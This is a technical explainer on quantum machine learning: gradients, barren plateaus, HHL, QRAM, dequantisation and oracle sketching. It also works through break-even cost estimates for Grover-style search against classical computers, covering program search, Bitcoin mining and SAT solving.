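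Jordan's algorithm is more useful here than for classical networks, but it needs more than one query because the loss is now an average of random results, not a number that the circuit calculates digit by digit. The computer must build up the required rotation through repeated queries. Under the formula in *Optimizing quantum optimization algorithms via faster quantum gradient computation* (2017), this rotation is about √d/ε² for d angles and accuracy ε. Estimating each slope separately takes about d/ε² runs, so Jordan's algorithm would save a factor of about √d, or 1,000 for a million angles. It requires an error-corrected computer that can run the model on a superposition of angle settings.

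### Barren plateaus

Many variational models have barren plateaus, which means that for almost all settings of the angles, the loss is so close to its average that the slopes are too small to measure. Suppose that n qubits each have their own angle, every measurement gives +1 or −1, and the loss is the average product of all n results. The loss is then cos θ₁ × cos θ₂ × … × cos θₙ. For random angles, each squared cosine averages 1/2, so the average squared loss is 2^(−n). With 60 qubits, the loss and its slopes are typically about a billionth in size, and it takes around 10^18 runs to tell them from zero.

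Using the average of the n results instead of their product solves the problem, because each slope is then about 1/n, which is easy to measure. But a classical computer can also calculate this loss easily by treating each qubit separately. In this toy model, it can calculate the product too, because the qubits are not entangled.

Cerezo, Larocca and colleagues (2023) argue in *Does provable absence of barren plateaus imply classical simulability?* that something similar happens in most models known to avoid barren plateaus. The loss measures the overlap between the input state and the measurement after the measurement is traced back through the circuit. For n qubits, both are vectors in a space with 4^n dimensions, or about 10^36 for 60 qubits, and two vectors in such a large space usually have almost no overlap. Known ways of avoiding this keep the calculation within a much smaller subspace.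 If the subspace has n³ dimensions, which is 216,000 for 60 qubits, a classical computer can store the vectors and calculate the loss.

In some cases the classical computer first needs measurements from a quantum device, for example to describe the input state. This could still give a quantum advantage, but the quantum computer would no longer be needed during training.

Cerezo and colleagues reached this conclusion by examining widely used designs one by one, not by proving a general theorem, and they constructed an artificial exception to it. A model with a barren plateau overall may also be trainable from a well-chosen starting point, and a classical simulation that takes polynomial time may still be too slow in practice. Even so, measurable gradients are not evidence that a model needs a quantum computer.

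### How quantum models perform in tests

In *Better than classical?* (2024), Bowles, Ahmed and Schuld ran one of the largest comparisons of quantum and classical models. They trained 12 influential quantum models to sort data points into two classes. They used six procedures to generate 160 datasets, which varied in difficulty or in the number of features. They simulated the quantum circuits without noise, using up to 18 qubits, and tuned each model's settings extensively. The classical models were standard ones, such as support vector machines and simple neural networks, rather than the most advanced available.

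The classical models generally did better. Almost all the quantum models did especially badly on what should have been the easiest task, separating two classes divided by a flat boundary. Models with both quantum and classical parts performed about as well as the classical part alone would suggest. When Bowles and colleagues removed entanglement from the quantum models, most did as well as before or better, even though a classical computer can simulate the simplified versions at large sizes. The tests gave no sign that quantum effects were helping, though they cannot show how models with hundreds of qubits would perform.

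More recent results are mixed. *Quantum vs. Classical Machine Learning* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared seven pairs of quantum and classical models and found no overall quantum advantage in prediction or training time, though the quantum models showed some promise in avoiding false positives. *Do We Really Need Quantum Machine Learning?* (2026) found that quantum models were more accurate on the MNIST images of handwritten digits, and that their lead grew with the number of features or training examples.

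MNIST results need careful reading because quantum models with few qubits usually cannot process the full images. Bowles and colleagues point out that shrinking the images to 4 × 4 pixels makes 70% of the test images identical to ones in the training set. Many studies also use only two of the ten digits, and a simple linear method can tell 0 from 1 with almost perfect accuracy.

A financial benchmark, *Quantum vs. Classical Machine Learning* (2026), reports that hybrid quantum networks predicted the direction of two stocks more accurately than classical networks with the same number of parameters, by 3.4 and 3.6 percentage points. Matching parameter counts isolates the effect of the design, but it is a weak test of practical value because a developer can easily add parameters to a small classical network.

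Selective publication also makes quantum models look better than they are. Bowles and colleagues reviewed 55 papers up to 2023. About 40% claimed that a quantum model had outperformed a classical one, and only three reported that it had not. The reviewers also simulated 100 researchers who each try 20 quantum models and publish only the best. The quantum models' true average score was 0.55, below the classical models' 0.65, but the published quantum scores averaged 0.74.

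## Loading data and reading out results

Many proposed machine learning algorithms, including the one for training large models by solving linear equations, are meant to gain an exponential speedup from quantum linear algebra. They need their input data in superposition and return their answers as quantum states, so loading the data and reading out the answer can take longer than the calculation itself.

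The sorting example mostly avoids this problem, because twenty short tests fit into the checker's circuit as constants. The problem arises when a checker scores a model on a large dataset, or when a model has to train on a large collection of code to learn which programs to propose.

### The linear-systems algorithm

A system of N linear equations has the form Ax = b, where A is a known table of coefficients (a matrix), b is a known list of numbers and x is the list of N unknowns. Fitting a linear model to data leads to such a system. A classical computer needs about N steps just to write down x. *Quantum algorithm for linear systems of equations* (Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd, 2008) presented an algorithm, usually called HHL, whose running time can grow as slowly as log N because it never writes x down.

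The algorithm uses the eigenvectors of A, which are the directions in which multiplying by A only rescales a vector. The scaling factor is the eigenvalue λ. To undo the multiplication, HHL divides each eigenvector's share of b by its eigenvalue:

1. Prepare log₂ N qubits in a state whose amplitudes are proportional to the entries of b.
2. Use phase estimation to write each eigenvector's eigenvalue into additional qubits. This requires simulating a quantum system whose behaviour A describes.
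3. Rotate one more qubit, the flag, so that its amplitude for the outcome 1 is C/λ, where C is a constant no larger than the smallest eigenvalue.
4. Run step 2 backwards to clear the eigenvalues.
5. Measure the flag. If the result is 1, the amplitudes of the remaining qubits are proportional to x. Otherwise, start again.

For example, the equations 0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ = 1 and 0.25x₁ + 0.75x₂ = 0 have a coefficient matrix with eigenvectors (1, 1), with eigenvalue 1, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue 0.5. The list b = (1, 0) is the sum of (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5). Dividing the first part by 1 and the second by 0.5 gives (0.5, 0.5) + (1, −1) = (1.5, −0.5), which solves the equations. With C = 0.5, measuring the flag gives 1 with probability 62.5%, and the final state then has amplitudes 0.95 and −0.32.

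Measuring this state returns "position 1" with probability 90% and "position 2" with probability 10%, not the numbers 1.5 and −0.5. Harrow and colleagues note that reading out all N entries of x would take at least N runs, which removes the exponential speedup. The algorithm is therefore useful only for learning an overall property of x. For example, if every unknown is 1 or −1, the state can be used to estimate what fraction of them are −1, as *New Developments in Quantum Algorithms* (2010) explains.

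### How the cost depends on the matrix

If each row of A has at most s nonzero entries, HHL's running time grows roughly as

log(N) × s² × κ²/ε,

where ε is the allowed error and κ, the condition number, is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. One factor of κ comes from phase estimation, which has to run longer to measure small eigenvalues accurately. The other comes from the flag, which may give 1 with a probability of only about 1/κ², so amplitude amplification needs about κ rounds.

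The conjugate gradient method, a standard classical algorithm, takes about N × s × √κ × log(1/ε) steps when all eigenvalues are positive. The table compares the two formulas for a billion equations with s = 10 and ε = 0.01, ignoring constant factors.

| Condition number κ | HHL | Conjugate gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 × 10^7 | 2 × 10^11 |
| 1,000 | 3 × 10^11 | 2 × 10^12 |
| 10,000 | 3 × 10^13 | 7 × 10^12 |

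Later algorithms need fewer steps. Childs, Kothari and Somma (2015), in *Quantum algorithm for systems of linear equations*, replaced the factor 1/ε with a power of log(1/ε). This speeds up preparing the state, but estimating a number from it to within ε still takes about 1/ε repetitions. *Quantum Linear System Solvers* (2024) surveys algorithms whose running time grows more slowly with s and κ. Harrow and colleagues showed that the running time cannot grow much more slowly than κ unless BQP equals PSPACE, which is highly unlikely.

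Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd also proved that no classical algorithm can match HHL in general unless classical computers can efficiently simulate all quantum computers. The proof turns any quantum circuit with T gates into a sparse linear system whose matrix describes a clock that applies the next gate at each tick. The solution is a superposition of the circuit's states at different times. With probability at least 1/10, measuring the clock gives a time when the circuit has finished. A fast classical solver could therefore reproduce the output of any quantum circuit, including one that runs Shor's factoring algorithm.

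### Aaronson's four conditions

In 2015, Scott Aaronson set out four conditions for HHL to give an exponential speedup in practice:

1. The computer can quickly prepare the state that represents b.
2. It can quickly simulate the system described by A, for instance because A is sparse and a formula gives its entries.
3. The condition number κ is small.
4. The user needs only a few properties of x, not the whole list.

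Failing just one condition can remove the quantum speedup, as happens when computing the steady temperature along a heated metal rod. If we divide the rod into N points, each equation links the temperature at one point to those of its two neighbours, so each row of A has at most three nonzero entries. With uniform heating, b is easy to prepare, and the user may want only the average temperature. But κ is about 0.4 × N², or 4 × 10^11 for a million points, and HHL's running time grows with the square of κ. Classical elimination solves the same system in a few million steps.

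Multiplying the equations by a second matrix, called a preconditioner, can sometimes lower κ. Harrow and colleagues discuss this option, but it requires finding a matrix that lowers κ and that a quantum computer can apply quickly.

In machine learning, the first condition often fails because the data is a list of measurements that no formula can generate. *An overview of quantum-inspired classical sampling* (Tang, 2019) gives the example of the swap test, which estimates the inner product of two vectors (the sum of the products of their matching entries). Once the quantum states encoding the vectors are ready, the test's running time grows only with the logarithm of the number of entries. But preparing those states from ordinary lists can take as long as calculating the inner product directly.

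### QRAM

Quantum random access memory (QRAM) would load such data quickly. It takes a superposition of addresses and attaches to each address the item stored there. If addresses 0 and 1 have amplitudes 0.6 and 0.8 and hold the numbers 5 and 9, a query produces a superposition of (0, 5) with amplitude 0.6 and (1, 9) with amplitude 0.8.

A query to N items can take about log N time if the hardware contains a tree of switches leading to all the items. Such a tree has about N switches, and *Quantum algorithms* names this hardware overhead as the main concern about QRAM. A billion items would need about a billion switches. If each switch needs a logical qubit (a reliable qubit built from many unreliable ones) and each logical qubit takes 1,000 physical qubits, the memory needs about a trillion physical qubits. A circuit with few qubits can do the same job, but it needs about N gates per query,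 much as the interpreter needs gates for every cell of its tape.

Ordinary memory also has circuitry for every item, but it can use its resources mainly for the one address that the processor requests, whereas a quantum query may involve every address at once. *From Bits to Qubits* (2026) explains that if each switch needs outside energy, control or error correction, the resources for one query grow in proportion to the size of the memory.

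Jaques and Rattew (2023), in *QRAM*, call this kind of memory active and object that the classical hardware controlling and correcting its switches could instead run a highly parallel classical algorithm, often just as fast. Suppose QRAM holds a billion records and one of them matches a request. Grover's algorithm needs about 25,000 queries in sequence, each involving a billion switches. A billion simple classical processors, each holding one record, can compare all the records with the request at once.

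Jaques and Rattew prove that active QRAM removes most of the asymptotic advantage of quantum linear algebra, though the details depend on the architecture. Passive QRAM, in which queries travel through the memory without outside intervention, would avoid this problem, but Jaques and Rattew found shortcomings in every proposal for it. They still consider QRAM built from ordinary quantum circuits useful in many applications.

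Unlike the quantum algorithm for the travelling salesman problem, Grover search over programs does not need QRAM, because the circuit computes each verdict from the program's bits instead of looking it up.

### Dequantisation

Even assuming QRAM needs no extra time or hardware, some exponential speedups have disappeared because researchers found classical algorithms that are almost as good. The best-known case is a recommendation algorithm that Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash published in 2017. A film service, for example, might have a table of ratings for m users and n films, with many ratings missing. If a few types of taste explain most of the ratings, the table is close to a matrix of low rank k. The quantum algorithm suggests a film that a given user will probably like, in time polynomial in k and the logarithms of m and n. Earlier classical methods took time polynomial in m and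 n themselves.

The algorithm requires the service to store the ratings in a tree. For a user with ratings 1, 2, 2 and 4, the leaves hold the squares 1, 4, 4 and 16. The next level holds the sums 5 and 20, and the root holds 25. A quantum computer with QRAM uses these sums to prepare a state with amplitudes 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8. Measuring it returns the fourth film with probability 0.64.

A classical computer can use the same tree to draw the same sample. It goes right at the root with probability 20/25 and right again with probability 16/20, which also gives 0.64. In 2018, Ewin Tang used this kind of sampling to build a classical algorithm that solves the same recommendation problem. Aaronson announced his student's result in *Customers who liked this quantum recommendation engine might also like its dequantization*.

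Tang's algorithm samples a small number of rows and columns, favouring those with large entries. In a low-rank table, these are enough to find the main types of taste. The algorithm then samples a film from an approximation of the user's completed row, without calculating the whole row. Its running time is also polynomial in k and the logarithms of m and n, though with larger exponents than the quantum algorithm's.

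Sampling can replace the swap test too. To estimate the inner product of x and y, a classical computer draws position i with probability proportional to x_i², calculates y_i/x_i, and multiplies this ratio by the sum of all the x_i². The average over many draws approximates the inner product. For vectors of length 1, about 1/ε² draws give an error of ε, however many entries the vectors have.

Dequantisation means replacing a quantum algorithm with a comparable classical one. Tang went on to dequantise quantum versions of nearest-centroid clustering and of principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data varies most. Other researchers extended the approach to low-rank regression and support vector machines. In each case the quantum algorithm seemed to have an exponential advantage because it had fast access to the data and the classical algorithms it was compared with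 did not. *Quantum machine learning via quantum linear algebra* emphasises that a fair comparison has to define the whole task, including readout.

Sampling works much less well on sparse matrices of high rank. A few rows can represent a table with ten types of taste, but they give little information about one with a billion independent directions. The hardness proof by Harrow and colleagues uses sparse, high-rank matrices, so a general dequantisation of HHL would let classical computers simulate all quantum computers. Quantum computers can also keep a polynomial speedup on low-rank problems.

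Finding a useful problem that meets all of HHL's conditions has proved difficult. gttp's *Quantum advantage on classical data* quotes a 2025 article by Ryan Babbush and colleagues on this point. Although researchers had cited HHL over 4,000 times, the team knew of no paper that identified a promising real-world use of it with a more than quadratic speedup.

### Quantum oracle sketching

*Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues, April 2026) proposes a way to load data without QRAM, called quantum oracle sketching. The computer receives ordinary data samples one at a time, applies a small quantum rotation for each, and then discards the sample.

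Suppose each sample is a program chosen at random from N possible programs, with a pass or fail verdict. The computer uses M samples to build one query of a quantum checker. For every pass, it rotates that program's amplitude by 180° × N/M, and for every fail it does nothing. With eight programs and 8,000 samples, each passing program turns up about 1,000 times, and its amplitude rotates by 0.18° each time, for a total of about 180°. This flips the sign of the amplitude, as an ordinary quantum checker does. Chance differences in how often each program appears typically change the total by about 5°, and taking more samples reduces this error.

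Random operations usually destroy interference. For general random rotations, the error grows as N²/M, so even a single query would need about N² samples. In oracle sketching, each sample affects only one program's amplitude, and errors on different programs do not add up. Zhao and colleagues prove that this reduces the error to about N/M.

An algorithm that makes Q queries needs fresh samples for each query, and each query's error must be about ε/Q to keep the total error at ε. This takes about N × Q²/ε samples in total, which Zhao and colleagues prove is optimal.

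By this formula, oracle sketching needs too many samples for unstructured program search. Grover's algorithm makes about √N queries, so it would need about N² samples. For 40-bit programs that is around 10^24 verdicts, while a classical computer needs at most 10^12 to test every program once. Oracle sketching is useful for algorithms that make very few queries, such as some linear algebra algorithms.

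### The theorem for classification

One of the main theorems concerns sorting items into two classes. In a set of film reviews, for example, each of the N items is a review, and each of the D features records how prominent a particular word is. The label y is +1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one. The method is a standard linear classifier, the least-squares support vector machine. It chooses a list of weights w that minimises

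‖Xw − y‖² + λ‖w‖²,

where X is the table of features, ‖ ‖² means the sum of squared entries, and λ here is a constant that keeps the weights small. Setting the slope of this expression to zero gives a system of linear equations for w. The classifier labels a new review by the sign of its inner product with w.

The quantum computer sketches X and y from the stream, solves the equations and holds w as a quantum state. It then makes random measurements on many copies of that state, using a readout method that Zhao and colleagues call interferometric classical shadows. The measurements produce a small classical model that can label any number of new items, provided each has few nonzero features and lies clearly on one side of the boundary.

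They prove that a quantum computer can do this with about N samples, up to logarithmic factors, and a memory that grows only as a power of log D. No classical machine with a memory of about D^0.99 or less can do the same. For a trillion features, log₂ D is about 40 and D^0.99 is about 760 billion. The data must be sparse and well-conditioned, and a linear rule must fit the labels reasonably well. Similar theorems cover linear systems and dimension reduction by principal component analysis.

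The classical limit comes from a task in which useful information is spread over successive blocks of N noisy samples. A machine must store information from one block to use the next. A memory of S bits can carry at most S bits across each boundary. M samples have about M/N boundaries, so the machine collects at most S × M/N bits in total. The hardest version of the task requires nearly N bits classically but only a constant number of quantum queries. With about N samples, a classical machine therefore needs a memory of nearly N bits. Zhao and colleagues then use an argument similar to the hardness proof for HHL to show that a classifier can solve this task.

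Unlike HHL's speed advantage, this limit does not depend on any unproven assumption about complexity classes, and it holds even if the classical machine has unlimited computing time between samples. When the data keeps changing while the underlying rule stays nearly the same, a classical machine with too little memory needs a number of samples that grows faster than any polynomial in N.

### Tests on film reviews and RNA data

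Zhao and colleagues estimated the savings on real datasets, including film reviews from the website IMDb and measurements of gene activity (RNA) in 68,000 individual blood cells. They compared how much memory each method needs for a given accuracy:

| Method | What it has to store | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Classical sparse-matrix methods, and quantum methods with QRAM | the dataset | at least one number per nonzero entry |
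| Classical streaming | the weights | about one number per feature |
| Quantum oracle sketching | a quantum state and a running average of the results | 2 log₂(N + 2D) + log₂(s + 1) + 3 logical qubits, plus one ordinary number |

Here, s is the largest number of nonzero entries in any row or column, and the logarithms are rounded up. A dataset with 50,000 items, 100,000 features and s = 1,000 would need 49 logical qubits.

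On the real datasets, oracle sketching needed fewer than 60 logical qubits. Counting one logical qubit as one stored number, this was about six orders of magnitude less memory than the methods that store the dataset and four orders less than the streaming methods. Merging features to save memory made the classical methods less accurate. Two streaming algorithms that learn which features to keep were up to 7 percentage points more accurate than simple merging at intermediate sizes, but only 0.2 points more accurate at the largest.

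Zhao and colleagues ran these tests on ordinary computers, without simulating the full quantum circuits. They calculated the exact classifier and relied on their proof that the quantum algorithm converges to it. The qubit counts are for predicting one new item at a time, without the readout step that produces a reusable classical model.

### An advantage in memory, not in speed

The quantum computer must still read about N samples, so it does not load data any faster than a classical computer. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a classical machine with enough memory to hold the dataset would take about as long as the quantum computer, and may be faster in practice because its gates are faster. They suggest that running many of the rotations in parallel could shorten the quantum computer's running time.

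These tests need little memory, since the 100,000 weights in the example above take up 400 kilobytes at 32 bits each. The memory savings would matter for much larger data streams. In Rambler's *Теоретики доказали преимущества квантовых компьютеров в системах ИИ*, Vedran Dunjko of Leiden University suggests the Large Hadron Collider as an application, because it discards most of its data for lack of storage. He also cautions that quantum computers could take over only some AI tasks from data centres.

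In *Unleashing the Advantage of Quantum AI*, an account of the work on Quantum Frontiers, Zhao claims that 300 logical qubits could outperform a classical machine built from every atom in the observable universe, but adds that this would require a dataset and a processing time on the scale of the universe. At a trillion samples per second, reading a dataset of 10^80 samples would take 10^68 seconds. Zhao also writes that the results do not yet imply any immediate use for large language models.

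In program search, the closest application would be a linear classifier that learns from past test results which candidates are worth testing in full. A quantum computer could train it with little memory but would still need to read as many results as a classical computer would.

### Reservations and replies

The Substack author amithagar, in *Quantum Computers Could Revolutionize AI*, objects that the machine does not exist and estimates that 60 logical qubits would require hundreds of thousands of physical ones. The post also quotes the paper as ignoring an "exponential runtime overhead" when it extrapolates to larger machines. The paper's current version describes both kinds of machine as having the same overhead of about N steps, which is compatible with the quoted phrase because N is exponential in the number of qubits.

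A classical algorithm might also catch up, as happened with recommendations. The theorem rules this out only for small-memory classical methods that have to work on every dataset meeting the conditions. Film reviews may be much easier than the artificial datasets in the proof, so a classical method might still catch up on them. As gttp points out, the tests used general-purpose classical methods and left comparisons with methods tuned to each dataset for later. Zhao and colleagues reply that their quantum algorithm works on any suitable dataset, while earlier quantum advantages often relied on specially constructed problems.

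Bouland, Ding and Jain (2026), in *Exponential quantum space advantage in random data streams*, point out that the classical lower bound assumes samples arrive in specially structured blocks, whereas real data may arrive in random order. They prove an exponential memory advantage for randomly ordered streams, but for Yamakawa and Zhandry's code problem rather than classification. They also prove one for some versions of optimal polynomial intersection, the main example for decoded quantum interferometry. Their results allow only one pass through the data. *Four Ways to Stream* (2026) describes related work by Wu and Yang, in which classical machines need much more memory even if they can read the stream many times.

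Markidis (2026), in *Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching*, points out two practical obstacles. The quantum state has to survive until the last sample arrives, and each new sample has to control a computation already in progress. Current quantum computers mostly run circuits submitted in advance, so Markidis tested an offline version in which a classical computer collects the samples and compiles them into a circuit. This version gives up the proven memory advantage because the classical computer has to store the circuit.

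The test task was to match DNA sequences that descend from the same parent. In a classical simulation with 32 sequences, 8,192 samples, about half the number of short DNA fragments in the data, gave 99% accuracy. Markidis compiled circuits for a smaller version with eight sequences. With 1,024 samples and nine qubits, the circuit needed about a million two-qubit gates, or roughly 1,000 per sample. Combining repeated rotations reduced the total to 398,000, still far too many for current quantum computers.

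## Counting the cost: when a quantum computer would finish first

When only one 40-bit program is a solution, a classical search needs about 670,000 times as many tests as Grover's algorithm needs rounds. The quantum computer therefore finishes first only if one round takes less than 670,000 times as long as one test. The length of a round depends on how fast a quantum computer can run the checker, which query counts don't measure.

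### The break-even rule

Babbush, McClean and colleagues (2021), in *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage*, turned this comparison into a formula. Suppose the quantum computer calls its checker M times and each call takes a time t_Q. The classical computer needs M^d calls of t_C each, where d is the power of the speedup, so d = 2 for a quadratic speedup. If the classical search runs on enough machines to make it S times faster, the total times are

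quantum time = M × t_Q

classical time = M^d × t_C / S.

The quantum computer wins if M^(d−1) is larger than t_Q × S / t_C. Small problems need few calls, so the classical computer wins those. The two times are equal when M = (t_Q × S / t_C)^(1/(d−1)), and multiplying this by t_Q gives the break-even time:

T* = t_Q × (t_Q × S / t_C)^(1/(d−1)).

For a quadratic speedup, the break-even time is t_Q² × S / t_C. Making the quantum checker ten times faster therefore divides the break-even time by 100, while making the classical checker ten times faster multiplies it by ten.

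S covers classical machines only, and quantum computers gain much less from sharing a search.

### Why a Toffoli gate takes 170 microseconds

Quantum checkers are slow mainly because of error correction. Good physical two-qubit gates fail roughly once in 1,000 uses, and a long search needs many billions of gates without an uncorrected error. Error correction stores each logical qubit in many physical ones. In the surface code, the usual choice for flat chips, the physical qubits form a grid. The machine repeatedly checks small groups of neighbouring qubits for errors without measuring the stored information. A classical program called a decoder then uses the results to work out which errors occurred.

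The code distance is the smallest number of physical errors that can change the logical qubit without being noticed. Incudini and Mazzola (2026), in *Practical advantage beyond the quadratic speedup limit with fully-quantum walks*, use this formula for the probability of a logical error per step, where p is the physical error rate:

0.03 × (p/0.01)^((distance + 1)/2).

If the physical error rate p is above 0.01, a larger code increases logical errors. At p = 0.001, raising the code distance by two makes logical errors ten times rarer. Babbush and colleagues assume a distance of about 30, at which one logical qubit takes roughly 1,800 physical qubits.

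The surface code can apply some gates, such as NOT and Hadamard, fairly directly. A Toffoli gate also needs a magic state, a specially prepared group of qubits that the gate uses up. Part of the machine, called a factory, makes magic states by combining many noisy ones and discarding batches that show errors. In the design that Babbush and colleagues used, a factory of about 130,000 physical qubits needs 5.5 rounds of error checking per unit of distance to make one state. A round takes about 1 microsecond (µs) on superconducting qubits, including decoding, so one Toffoli gate takes

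5.5 × 30 × 1 µs = 165 µs,

which they round to 170 µs. A clock cycle of a 3 GHz processor is about 515,000 times shorter, and in one cycle the processor can do a 64-bit multiplication that would take thousands of Toffoli gates.

The gap is even wider for whole machines. *Energetics of Fault-Tolerant Spin-Qubit Quantum Computation* (2026) compares a 1 µs quantum gate with the supercomputer El Capitan, which completes about a trillion arithmetic operations in that time.

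Most of the delay comes from error correction rather than the physical qubits. If one check of the qubits takes 100 nanoseconds, a Toffoli gate takes 1,700 times as long. Babbush and colleagues therefore expect the largest gains from faster decoding and faster factories.

### Break-even times for small checkers

A quantum computer takes 17 milliseconds to run a checker with only 100 Toffoli gates. A classical processor takes 33 nanoseconds if it needs one clock cycle per gate. With a quadratic speedup, the quantum computer therefore finishes first only if the search takes it more than 2.4 hours. Babbush and colleagues regard 100 gates as close to the minimum, because one round of Grover's algorithm on 100 qubits needs about that many even without a checker.

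That figure assumes a single classical core. Even a laptop has around ten, and the quantum computer may need thousands of classical processors just for decoding. If 3,000 cores worked on the search instead, the break-even time would be about ten months, which Babbush and colleagues round to a year.

A more realistic example is simulated annealing on a model of 512 interacting magnetic spins. One quantum update takes about 2,600 Toffoli gates, or 440 milliseconds, while optimised classical code takes 7 nanoseconds per update. The quantum computer breaks even after 320 days, on a problem that needs 4 × 10^15 classical updates. Most problems of this size need far fewer, so the quantum computer would only break even on larger ones, where each update also takes longer.

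| Checker | Classical parallel speedup | Quadratic | Cubic | Fourth power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 gates | 1 | 2.4 hours | 12 seconds | 1.4 seconds |
| 100 gates | 1,000 | 100 days | 6.4 minutes | 14 seconds |
| Annealing | 1 | 320 days | 58 minutes | 2.9 minutes |
| Annealing | 1,000 | 880 years | 1.3 days | 29 minutes |
| Annealing | 1,000,000 | 880,000 years | 40 days | 4.9 hours |

The annealing figures for cubic and fourth-power speedups are hypothetical, because Babbush and colleagues do not expect annealing to speed up that much. They know of only a few fourth-power speedups, such as one for finding a hidden signal in a large, noisy, multidimensional table.

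Exponential speedups break even much sooner. According to *Quantum-classical crossover in fault-tolerant quantum dynamics simulation* (2026), a quantum computer simulates the motion of interacting quantum particles faster than a classical one once the system has more than a few tens of sites. For the quantum Fourier transform, *Energetics of Fault-Tolerant Spin-Qubit Quantum Computation* puts the break-even point at about 60 qubits for time and under 50 for energy.

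### The sorting example

The following calculation applies the break-even rule to the search for a sorting program. It does not come from a published paper.

The toy interpreter needs about 250 Toffoli gates per step. If the checker runs twenty tests of 100 steps each, that is 500,000 gates, and undoing the work takes as many again. One query then takes a million Toffoli gates, or 170 seconds. At one clock cycle per gate, the classical checker takes 330 µs. The break-even time against one core is

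170² / 0.00033 ≈ 88 million seconds,

or about 2.8 years. Against 3,000 cores it is about 8,300 years.

The quantum search breaks even with one core at programs of about 38 bits, and with 3,000 cores at about 61 bits. For 40-bit programs, the quantum search would take 4.4 years, one core would take 5.8 years on average, and 3,000 cores would take about 17 hours.

Babbush and colleagues estimate that using many factories at once could make Toffoli gates 10 to 100 times faster. The table includes both cases.

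| Time per Toffoli gate | Classical cores | Quadratic | Cubic | Fourth power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 170 µs | 1 | 2.8 years | 34 hours | 3.8 hours |
| 170 µs | 3,000 | 8,300 years | 77 days | 2.3 days |
| 17 µs | 3,000 | 83 years | 2.4 days | 2.5 hours |
| 1.7 µs | 3,000 | 10 months | 1.9 hours | 7 minutes |

Only the quadratic column applies to a search that uses nothing but the checker's answers, because the square-root bound rules out the other two.

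These figures favour the quantum computer, because an ordinary processor needs fewer than 250 clock cycles for one step of such a simple machine and can reject most candidates after the first test. If each core checks a million candidates per second, t_C is 1 µs, and the break-even time rises to about 920 years against one core and 2.7 million years against 3,000 cores.

For an AI developer, 3,000 cores is not a large number. Wolf and colleagues note that training the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model took 21 days on 2,048 graphics processors, each far more powerful than a single core.

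### How cheap a round would have to be for guided search

If a language model writes a passing program once in a million tries, amplitude amplification needs about 785 rounds. Each round must take less time than about 1,270 ordinary tries to beat one classical processor, or about 1.3 tries to beat 1,000 processors working in parallel.

If the model has a billion weights and each program has 1,000 tokens, each try takes about 10^12 multiplications. *The Fast for the Curious* (McArdle, Dalzell and colleagues, 2025) notes that one graphics processor can perform more than 10^13 arithmetic operations per second. At that rate, a try takes 0.1 seconds and a million tries take 28 hours. To finish in the same time, the quantum computer has to complete each round in 127 seconds.

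A quantum computer that takes 170 µs per Toffoli gate can run about 750,000 of them in 127 seconds. But each round runs the model twice, which takes about 5 × 10^14 gates, or 2,700 years at that speed. To keep up with a single graphics processor, the quantum computer would have to run each gate in a quarter of a trillionth of a second, about 700 million times faster.

A better model makes the comparison worse for the quantum computer, because the number of quantum rounds falls more slowly than the number of classical tries. A slow checker is also a problem. AlphaEvolve can spend 100 compute-hours checking one candidate. If each classical clock cycle became one Toffoli gate, a quantum computer would need about 5,900 years for the same check.

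### Two searches with detailed estimates

Bitcoin mining should suit Grover's algorithm better. Miners look for an input whose hash, a scrambled number computed from the input, falls below a target. The checker is short, and nobody knows a better method than trying inputs.

*Kardashev scale Quantum Computing for Bitcoin Mining* (Dallaire-Demers, 2026), funded by the quantum-security company BTQ Technologies, estimates what Bitcoin mining would take on a quantum computer. Each Grover round needs about 300,000 T gates, which use up magic states, and more than 99% of those gates are for computing the hash. The network adds a new block about every ten minutes, so a miner has to finish within that time. One quantum computer is too slow, and making the search k times faster takes k² machines. At the difficulty of January 2025, when about one input in 2^79 passed, the estimate is around 10^23 physical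 qubits.

If one input in 2^32 passed, the quantum miner would still need about 100 million qubits. According to the efficiency figures in the same paper, an ordinary mining machine can compute 2^32 hashes with less than a tenth of a joule.

Factory scheduling has a more complicated checker. In *Assessing the Requirements for Industry Relevant Quantum Computation*, Krolo, Erdmann and colleagues (2024) studied a car plant that chooses daily working hours for a body shop and a paint shop. With 16 options per day, there are 16^n schedules for n days. One Grover round would take on the order of seconds on superconducting hardware that might be available in the near term. To beat a classical search through all the schedules, the quantum computer would need error rates of at most one in a million and measurements that take less than 10 nanoseconds, compared with 140 and 500 nanoseconds for the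 study's reference measurements. For large scheduling problems, planners use heuristics that are much faster than exhaustive search, so the real requirements are even stricter.

### More favourable estimates

Omanakuttan and colleagues make the most detailed case for a practical speedup in optimisation. They estimate that QAOA with amplitude amplification would break even with the classical solver Sparrow on random 8-SAT at 179 variables, after 15 hours. The estimate assumes a quantum computer with 73.9 million physical qubits, an error rate of one in 1,000 and error-checking rounds of 1 µs. At 233 variables, the quantum computer would take 82 hours and be 100 times faster than Sparrow.

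The estimate is more favorable than that of Babbush and colleagues partly because the speedup is larger. The fitted formula for QAOA gives a fourth-power speedup over Sparrow with 623 layers, but only a quadratic speedup with 71 layers, which raises the break-even time to 3 years. The machine also has enough factories to supply magic states as fast as the circuit uses them. It can start processing about n/12 clauses at the same time because many clauses have no variables in common.

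The classical solver ran on only 46 cores in this comparison. Omanakuttan and colleagues gave it as much power as the quantum computer's decoders use, 269 watts, which leaves out the rest of the quantum machine. They also considered the MareNostrum 5 supercomputer with all its 725,760 cores:

| Assumptions | Variables at break-even | Time | Physical qubits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow gains less from each extra core | 203 | 65 hours | 45 million |
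| Sparrow's speed grows in proportion to the cores | 296 | 21 days | 154 million |
| As in the first row, with better quantum hardware | 177 | 2.9 hours | 8.9 million |
| As in the second row, with better quantum hardware | 271 | 22 hours | 30 million |

"Better quantum hardware" means that magic states take a fifth of the resources, error-correction cycles run five times faster, and physical errors are ten times rarer. The first and third rows also assume that the quantum computer works through the clauses more slowly to save qubits.

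Omanakuttan and colleagues point out that the fitted formula comes from circuits with few layers and may not hold for 623 layers. They also left out the time needed to move information between distant qubits. Program search would benefit less from their methods, because an interpreter has to finish each step before starting the next, while the clauses of an 8-SAT formula can be processed in any order.

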